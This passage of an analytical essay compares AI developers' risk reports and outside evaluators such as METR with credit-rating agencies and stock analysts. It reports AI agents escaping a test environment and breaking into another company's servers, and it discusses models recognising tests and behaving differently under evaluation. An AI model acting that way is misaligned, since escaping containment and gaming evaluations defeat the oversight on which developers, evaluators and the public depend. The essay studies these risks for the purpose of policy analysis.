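METR's work may have hastened that statement, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Anthropic had already warned that the threshold was close. It was also about to sell shares, and leaving out an important fact could have made it liable to investors. The admission wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interest, because faster progress brings extra obligations under the policy but also appeals to people buying the shares.

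### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the November findings. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. METR used most of them to analyze data.

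Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

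Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw two possible explanations: the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Also, if Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025, the later acceleration looks larger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the result. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's researchers disagreed with one another, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment twelve times faster may still have to wait weeks for a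 training run to finish.

Access made a difference to the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. Scores for unreleased models made that argument much harder to maintain. An outsider without access would have been like the investor-paid agency that missed the frauds, although Anthropic's internal models involved no deception.

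METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had measured. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests from METR. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which leaves open how far the gains extend to messier work.

### Vetoes and redactions

A developer that controls access can also ask for control over what the reviewer publishes. METR accepted different terms for different work. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests. Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter their conclusions.

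| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
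| Assessment of acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

A veto lets a developer choose among honest results, as rating shopping does. Suppose ten reviewers examine a developer's models and three reach harsh conclusions. If the developer blocks those three, the public sees seven sincere, favorable reviews. Anthropic's restraint in October counts in its favor, but readers can't know how many reviews a developer has blocked unless someone publishes a list of every review that began.

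Redaction tends to remove more of an assessment's evidence than of its conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, but they can't repeat the analysis.

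Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because a competitor would gain a great deal from knowing which parts of the research AI speeds up most. If acceleration is dangerous, spreading the method would also increase the danger. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

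The redactions also don't seem designed to make Anthropic look slower or safer. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence for acceleration was stronger than what it could print. But the redactions hid METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow AI research down, too. A government would want that analysis when deciding how quickly to act. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

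Anthropic changed its terms during these months. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis under this arrangement. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The October review that Anthropic could have blocked appeared five days after this announcement, but METR had already agreed to do it under the old terms.

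Removing the veto is the more important change, because under the new terms Anthropic can't keep an unwelcome conclusion from the public, though it can make the conclusion harder to verify.

### How independent METR is

When material is redacted, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, so METR's own incentives matter. METR takes no fees from developers, so it avoids the most direct conflict of interest that rating agencies have. But it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, and both are valuable.

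*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR itself reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not legally audit a client, and regards free tokens worth millions of dollars as a form of payment. METR had about 35 employees while Anthropic had thousands, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

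Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded a program at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges concedes having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR when RAND received it.

The funding argument is the weakest of these. METR could probably survive the loss of any one grant of that size, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's donors also tend to worry about AI and might prefer an alarming finding to a reassuring one, which would bias METR in the opposite direction from the one Gyges has in mind.

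METR's dependence on access is harder to dismiss. Analysts shade their quarterly forecasts partly because managers can stop talking to them. Anthropic could likewise stop talking to METR, which can't do its most valuable work without inside access. METR has some protection because it works with several developers, and because Anthropic would attract attention if it expelled a reviewer soon after publicly announcing the arrangement.

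METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its social ties are. It told the public in writing that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate. It later said that the company might have crossed a threshold while telling the public it was below a factor of two. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have written either statement. Gyges wrote in September, before the second statement and before Anthropic changed its terms. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to release.

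Gyges objects most strongly to Amodei's September comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and METR has no power to make Anthropic do anything. But legal authority doesn't guarantee a good check. German supervisors had powers that METR lacks, and they still approved the risk models that later understated default rates. An examiner also needs the skill and time to find the flaw, which is a serious problem for two and a half people studying a company of Anthropic's size.

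More reviewers would help with that, and Anthropic is adding some. It also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has held early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic says that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. Accenture is an awkward case because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell Claude-based services to its own clients, which makes it what finance calls an affiliated analyst.

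A larger group of reviewers can become stricter or more lenient, depending on how Anthropic uses it. If several reviewers see the same evidence and each can publish, one stubborn reviewer can force the others to address an unwelcome finding, as Whitney did. If Anthropic picks one reviewer for each model and strict reviewers are less likely to be hired again, reviewers have a reason to be lenient because they are competing for the work, as Fitch was.

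## Rare disasters and the limits of a good record

The rating agencies had a respectable record when they began to grade CDOs. Companies with lower grades did default more often. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) reports that Fitch, working from historical data, put the ten-year chance of default at 0.19% for a company rated AAA, 3.74% for BBB and about 28% for B. Investors who trusted the same grades on CDOs lost enormous sums in 2007 and 2008. CDO grades depended on a quantity that the agencies had never needed to estimate for corporate bonds.

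### Two bonds and one assumption

That quantity is correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default together. Coval and colleagues explain it with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of defaulting. Each bond pays $1, or nothing if it defaults. A bank pools the bonds and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche pays nothing only if both do.

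If the bonds default independently, both default 10% of 10% of the time, so the senior tranche has a 1% chance of loss. It is ten times safer than the bonds behind it. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche has a 10% chance of loss and pooling has achieved nothing. For a default probability p and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the chance that both default is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%.

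Each bond's own risk is 10% in all of these cases, so an agency could grade every bond perfectly and still be wrong about the senior tranche's risk by a factor of ten. With three bonds and three tranches, the error could reach a factor of a hundred, because the senior tranche's risk is 0.1% if defaults are independent but 10% if the three bonds always default together. Agencies that rated companies one at a time could ignore ρ, so their good record was no evidence that they could estimate it.

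Errors grow further when a bank builds a CDO from pieces of other CDOs. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds. Each bond was rated just below investment grade and had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years. The middle tranche of each CDO was rated BBB-minus, the lowest investment grade. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a new CDO, whose own middle tranche was rated AAA. Raising the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% would lower the bonds' rating by two notches, but it lowered this AAA tranche's rating by nine. At 10%, the tranche lost half its expected value.

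The senior tranches of the original 40 CDOs were much sturdier. Doubling the bonds' default probability cut these tranches' expected payment by only 0.01%, although their rating fell to A-plus. The danger lay mostly in the second round of packaging, which was common by 2006. Banks packaged subprime mortgages into securities divided into tranches, then packaged the middle tranches, often rated BBB, into CDOs.

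### Predicted and actual defaults

*The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) compares the default probabilities in S&P's CDO software in June 2006 with the defaults that had occurred by July 2009. The figures are for subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007, which were pooled to make CDOs, and not for CDO tranches themselves.

| Original rating | Predicted to default within three years | Defaulted by July 2009 |
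|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Securities rated A defaulted more than 300 times as often as predicted. Those rated AAA defaulted twelve times as often as predicted, but only one in a thousand defaulted.

CDOs built from the BBB securities did far worse. MacKenzie counts their "events of default", which usually mean that the pool has become worth less than the face value of the tranches originally rated AAA. By 2009, about 30% of the CDOs of asset-backed securities issued in 2005 had had an event of default, as had more than 80% of those issued in 2007. Coval and colleagues report that 27 of 30 such AAA tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 had been downgraded to junk by the following summer.

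MacKenzie argues that the agencies gave credit for diversification twice. Their mortgage groups took into account that a security backed by mortgages from many regions is fairly safe from local bad luck. Their CDO groups then gave further credit for combining many such securities. But the main risk left in those securities was a nationwide fall in house prices, which threatened all of them at once.

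The good record of mortgage securities helped hide the problem. Very few had defaulted, but the rule of three holds only for independent cases. The United States had not had a large nationwide fall in house prices since the 1930s, so the good performance of thousands of securities in a rising market was closer to one observation than to thousands of independent ones.

### Mistaken models or bad incentives

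All this could have been an honest mistake about correlation. If so, the agencies' conflict of interest would matter much less than critics think.

S&P's software used a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of loan. This correlation is slightly different from the ρ above, so it can't be used directly in the two-bond formula. MacKenzie, who interviewed 77 people from the market, traces the number to 2001. S&P had chosen it for companies in the same industry, partly because it gave results similar to those of an older method. One interviewee said that S&P tried to estimate a separate figure for mortgage securities but had too few defaults to get a stable answer. It used 0.3 for them as well, and Moody's used a similar figure. The choice even looked cautious, because one study of losses on mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 had found an average correlation of only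 0.06.

The figure was also very convenient. Another interviewee thought that at a correlation of 0.5, CDOs made from BBB mortgage securities would not have been worth creating. Out of curiosity, some CDO specialists at one agency modeled the mortgages underlying the securities in about 2006 and found a correlation of about 0.8. They weren't responsible for rating these CDOs and considered their method simplistic, so they never wrote it up.

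MacKenzie puts more weight on how the agencies divided the work than on fees. His best evidence is a comparison with CDOs built from tranches of *corporate* CDOs. The issuer paid for those ratings too, but one department handled both layers and examined the companies' underlying debts. The resulting ratings made such deals less profitable to create, and the market stayed comparatively small. He also points out that the agencies' standards for mortgage securities slipped only modestly between 2005 and 2007. The share of a typical deal rated below AAA fell from about 24% to 19%, which can't explain defaults at 300 times the predicted rate.

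Some people who stood to lose their own firm's money made the same mistake. A trading group at Morgan Stanley doubted mortgages enough to bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities, but it also took on the risk of the safest CDO tranches and lost $9 billion.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, tests the fee explanation by examining ratings after there were almost no fees left to win. Banks issued $182 billion of subprime CDOs in 2006 and $95 million in 2008. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted losses of principal on 292 of the 400 mortgage securities in a widely followed set of indices. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 as investment grade, including 24 as AAA. In July, UBS named 257 securities that it expected to lose everything, and all of them eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade. Lucas concludes that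 S&P's analysts weren't good at judging credit. The UBS forecasts seem to be partly his own work, which makes them a questionable benchmark, but market prices at the time implied similarly heavy losses.

This is good evidence that the ratings would not have become accurate as soon as the fees stopped, but weaker evidence that the conflict did no harm. S&P had other reasons to downgrade slowly, since each downgrade meant admitting that the original rating had been wrong while investors were looking for someone to sue. The US government sued S&P in 2013, and S&P settled for $1.5 billion. Lucas himself blames the fee arrangement for S&P's lack of skill. He argues that S&P stopped being good at credit analysis because it could make money for decades without being good at it. On his account, the conflict caused the mistaken models by eroding S&P's skill much earlier.

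The two causes are hard to separate because a conflict of interest can bias an estimate more when data are scarce. In the earlier formula, B/c, the bias grows as the penalty for error, c, weakens. That penalty depends on someone being able to show the error. When reasonable people could defend values as far apart as 0.06 and 0.8, c is close to zero across that range, and even a weak preference can determine the result.

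Fees can bias a rating agency's figures even if nobody deliberately chooses the convenient number. If S&P had started with 0.8, the banks would have complained at once and given S&P good reason to recheck the figure, but nobody complained about 0.3. Coval and colleagues quote an email from an SEC report in which an analyst worried that her agency's model missed half of a deal's risk, but wrote of such deals that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Her agency had a bad model, and its bad incentive made fixing the model less urgent. Griffin and Tang found that one agency added the most AAA to the CDOs with the weakest model results, which also suggests that better models alone would not have been enough.

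### Risk reports built in layers

In AI risk reports, as with the senior tranche, a catastrophe often requires several things to go wrong together. The model must have a dangerous ability and be inclined to use it harmfully, and the safeguards must fail to stop it. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic combines its claim that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely with claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

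Suppose each of the three layers has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000. A reader who finds each 10% estimate reasonable may accept the result without noticing that it also depends on the failures being independent.

The layers could fail together if assumptions they share are wrong. If a model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them, testers may underestimate its abilities and overestimate its good intentions. Safeguards that worked well against staged misbehavior may then do worse against real misbehavior. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that abilities and inclinations could change suddenly in a larger model, which would make its experience with earlier models a poor guide to both.

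Test questions can also leak into a developer's training data, which makes the tests less informative about real use. Anthropic had an instance of its Mythos 5 model check a draft of the August report against internal records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked in. The reviewer may also share flaws with the models it was assessing because they are all Claude models, as the review acknowledged in its opening.

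A small chance of a shared flaw can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance that testers have been misled in some such way, and that each layer would then have a 50% chance of failing instead of 10%. The total risk is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.0072

or about 1 in 140, which is seven times the original figure. Each layer's own chance of failure rises only from 10% to 12%. An outside reviewer who examined the layers one at a time would find almost nothing to object to, just as an agency could grade both bonds correctly and misjudge the tranche.

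Anthropic does not literally multiply probabilities, and its staff clearly know that the layers are connected. An earlier document, the company's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, made a separate claim about whether the model could undermine the alignment assessment, and addressed the model's ability to recognize tests there. That is the right problem to work on. If the model may be recognizing tests, running another hundred adds little compared with finding evidence that would still count if it recognized every one, even if that evidence is less precise.

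### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined a more general version of this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example was physicists' assurances that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. A calculation that gives a tiny probability of disaster, they pointed out, gives the probability *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability is

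P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk from a model is 1 in 10,000. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and would put the risk at 2% without it. Then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900. More than 90% of that comes from the second term. If the developer had claimed a risk of one in a billion, the reader's answer would have improved only to 1 in 1,000. Cutting the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%, perhaps through a thorough outside review, would do far more, and bring the risk down to about 1 in 3,300.

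The flaw is often an omission that nobody noticed. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert, an error that checking their arithmetic would not have revealed.

The reader has to supply the 2% in the formula, which is their estimate of the risk without the developer's argument, and people disagree enormously about that. Someone who would start at 1 in 100,000 has no reason to raise their estimate. A flawed argument can also still reach a true conclusion, so a reader who assumed disaster whenever the reasoning failed would badly overestimate the risk.

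Anthropic made this kind of adjustment in words when it raised its misalignment rating in August 2026. The old rating of "very low" dated from October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) added that the risk was "not fully negligible". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" that rating but raised it to allow for uncertainty, and senior people at the company argued on both sides. The cybersecurity incidents that prompted the increase gave readers less reason to trust the argument as a whole, so raising the rating was reasonable even if the incidents refuted no particular step.

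### Eleven months without filters

The August report also disclosed a failure that Anthropic had left out of its earlier reasoning about biological weapons. Since May 2025, the company had deployed some models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build such a weapon. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic concedes that many of the outside vendors responsible for vetting these contractors screened them inadequately.

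One setting, meant only for internal use, had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping that would have alerted a reviewer to the traffic. If someone had assumed a 10% chance that the blocking would fail and a separate 10% chance that nobody would notice, they would have put the risk of both at 1%. Because both depended on the same setting, the true figure would have been close to 10%.

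Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That is probably right, but Anthropic can't tell from the flagged conversations how many harmful ones the search missed.

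Anthropic published its February risk report while the filters were still off. It now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has raised its assessment of the biological risk at that time from very low to low. The report also had a gap in its argument about automated research, which METR found.

These omissions make a 5% chance of a flaw look optimistic, if a flaw means any important omission. However, neither led to a known catastrophe, and METR still agreed that the risk from automated research was very low. The formula uses the chance of a flaw serious enough to make the estimate useless, and two omissions in one report can't establish that chance. Anthropic drew a more cautious lesson, writing that the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its August argument about misalignment includes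 the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered the important ways things could go wrong. The missing filters show how such a claim can be wrong without anyone being dishonest.

Anthropic's disclosure does not show that it is less careful than developers that have disclosed nothing similar. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he would have expected mistakes at least this bad and was surprised that the company chose to reveal them. A competitor with the same gap and no published report would look safer to an outsider. S&P, by comparison, kept many hopeless mortgage securities at investment grade long after others had published their doubts.

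### No price and no second try

Investors in 2007 had a warning independent of the rating agencies. Traders could buy and sell insurance against losses on subprime mortgage securities through a set of indices called the ABX, and the price of that insurance was public. By the end of 2007, according to Lucas, ABX prices implied losses of 71% to 81% on securities originally rated BBB-minus. S&P moved one AAA tranche into its distressed grades only in July 2008, eleven months after UBS had predicted severe losses on it.

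The market's warning came late. The ABX only started trading in January 2006 and first fell sharply in early 2007, after lenders had made most of the bad loans. But it fell early enough to show that the ratings were wrong while S&P was still defending them.

No market price measures the risk of the worst AI outcomes. Anthropic's share price reflects the earnings investors expect, and shareholders can lose only what they invested, whether the company goes bankrupt or helps cause a catastrophe. A trader who thought a risk report was far too optimistic could bet against the shares, but if an extreme catastrophe followed, there might be no functioning market in which to collect the winnings. Prices can respond to smaller incidents, and insurers may refuse to cover some risks, but neither gives a number that people could compare with a developer's claim that the risk is "low".

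The financial losses were severe but also recoverable. The International Monetary Fund estimated them at $1.4 trillion in October 2008. Governments rescued the banks, and the rating agencies could study the defaults and revise their models. Coval and colleagues recommended that agencies treat their own estimates of default and correlation as uncertain, which would leave far fewer tranches with an AAA rating. An agency can learn that lesson from a crash and apply it to the next CDO, but some of the outcomes covered in AI risk reports would leave no one able to apply it. Developers therefore have to allow for uncertainty in their assumptions before the first failure.

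Developers have one advantage over the agencies in that they can stage many of the failures they worry about, as often as they like. S&P could not cause a national fall in house prices to see which tranches survived. But developers can stage only the failures they have thought of, and nobody had thought of the contractors' platforms.

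## What financial reforms changed, and their counterparts for AI

Regulators rewrote the rules for analysts after the dot-com crash and for rating agencies after 2008. Researchers have compared forecasts and ratings from before and after the changes. Some reforms reduced bias, one seems to have made ratings less accurate, and others are too new to judge. The reforms act on different parts of the earlier formula for bias, B/c. Keeping analysts away from bankers lowers B, the gain from optimism, and legal liability raises c, the penalty for error. Disclosure is supposed to leave both unchanged and let readers correct for the bias.

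### Warning the reader

A bank that publishes research on a company must tell readers if it also does business with that company. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this kind of disclosure on 147 students. Some students acted as estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in six jars and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. The other students acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenters passed to an estimator.

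The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when an estimator's guess was accurate suggested $16.48. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about this conflict, and $24.16 if a note in large bold type disclosed it. Disclosure tripled the average overstatement, from $2 to $6. Estimators who read the note discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their guesses were worse than those of estimators who had no warning.

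The same researchers examined two explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect readers to discount what they say. They may also feel less obliged to hold back once they have warned the reader.

Other experiments found that disclosure helped when readers could see how earlier advice had turned out or could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. The advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, so anyone who went outside it was lying, and in one experiment the system automatically punished liars whenever the reader asked for sanctions. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but a warning does work better when readers can tell a lie from an honest mistake. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping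 a Clean Reputation*, later ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

A developer's judgment that a risk is "low" resembles the advice in the original experiment, because it falls within a wide range that an honest person could defend. Readers already know that Anthropic sells the models it assesses, so a formal statement of that conflict would tell them little, and it might make the staff who write the report more comfortable with a convenient assumption. The experiment does not count against publishing evidence, though, because estimators who could have examined the jars themselves would not have needed the advice.

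### Walls between analysts and bankers

In 2003, US regulators reached the Global Settlement, worth about $1.4 billion, with ten investment banks that had published favorable research to win banking business. Two more banks joined in 2004. The settlement required a chaperone at conversations between analysts and investment bankers, and bankers lost their influence over analysts' pay. The banks also had to pay for independent research and give it to their customers.

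Barber and colleagues reported in 2006 that "buy" ratings fell from about three quarters of all analyst recommendations in 2000 to under half by mid-2003. We can't attribute the whole drop to the settlement, because share prices also collapsed in those years and a separate rule from 2002 made every firm publish how many of its ratings were buys, holds and sells.

Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that after the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Although the reforms removed much of the measurable bias, recommendations became less informative overall, partly because many banks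 had replaced a five-step scale with a three-step one.

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) separated the settlement's effect from that of the rules introduced around the same time. The rules applied to every firm, but the settlement bound only the banks that signed it. Affiliated analysts became much less biased at those banks and stayed biased at the large banks that did not sign. The banks that signed had also just paid heavy penalties and been publicly embarrassed, so the walls between research and investment banking may not explain the whole difference.

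That result matters because the settlement no longer requires firms to separate analysts from investment bankers. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) records that the agency consented on December 5, 2025 to end the remaining requirements, and a federal court has since approved the change. The separation between analysts and bankers now depends only on Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator. The rule bars investment bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay, but a chaperone is optional when bankers and analysts talk.

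Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that analysts might become corrupt again. In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, answers that the rule covers more than 250 firms that the settlement did not cover. He adds that in 2014 analysts at several banks bound by the settlement improperly courted a company planning to sell shares, and that FINRA punished them under its own rules. Cook is defending a rule his organization wrote, but his example shows that walls can fail. But Corwin and colleagues found that the earlier version of FINRA's rules had little effect on its own at large banks. FINRA strengthened those rules in 2015, and nobody yet knows how analysts will behave under them without the settlement.

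An AI developer could build a similar wall around the staff who write its risk reports. The people responsible for launching a model would have no say in those employees' pay or promotion and would not see the report until its conclusions were final. The wall would lower B less than it did at a bank, because a bank analyst writes about other companies, whereas safety staff at a developer usually own shares in the company whose product they assess. A finding that delays a profitable model costs them money even if no manager mentions it.

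### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred investment bankers from retaliating against analysts at their own firm over unfavorable research, but it left the firm free to discipline an analyst for other reasons. The protection therefore depends on whether someone can establish the real reason for the discipline, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard that can be.

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident it disclosed in July, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

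OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

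Some details have come out in other ways. On October 29, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes their letter and reports that OpenAI had checked the three employees' personal phones. The company reportedly found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organization Redwood Research.

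Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni was negotiating with other companies about ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

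Wang's case is different. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department failed to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers have an interest in appearing blameless. People use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to enforce confidentiality, because a company that can't trust its staff with secrets will be less willing to let outside reviewers in. Both accounts could be partly true if the three broke a rule that managers had rarely enforced.

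The dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting problems, whatever the reason for them. If twenty people know about a flaw in a safety test and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Investment bankers put the same kind of pressure on analysts.

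California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects employees who assess catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside reviewers such as METR. Korbak and his colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would protect careful employees and make it harder for a company to hide retaliation behind a vague policy.

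### Making false statements expensive

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and gave the SEC more power to punish them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the law and found no sign that they had become more accurate. The agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative grades for companies that did not default within a year. Investors also learned less from the agencies' downgrades than before.

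This makes sense if investors sue over generous ratings but hardly ever over harsh ones. Suppose each notch of generosity costs an agency L if it proves unjustified, and each notch of harshness costs S. The agency loses least by choosing a rating for which

chance that the rating proves too generous = S/(S + L)

If a rating agency loses as much from a rating that is too generous as from one that is too harsh, it reports its middle estimate, which has a 50% chance of being too generous. If it loses nine times as much from generosity, it chooses a rating low enough that the chance is only 10%. Every borrower then gets a worse grade, although the agency knows no more about any of them than before.

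Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that neither the business cycle nor the mix of companies explained the change. But they studied corporate bonds, whose ratings had never been the main problem, so their result doesn't show how liability would have affected the ratings of CDOs in 2006.

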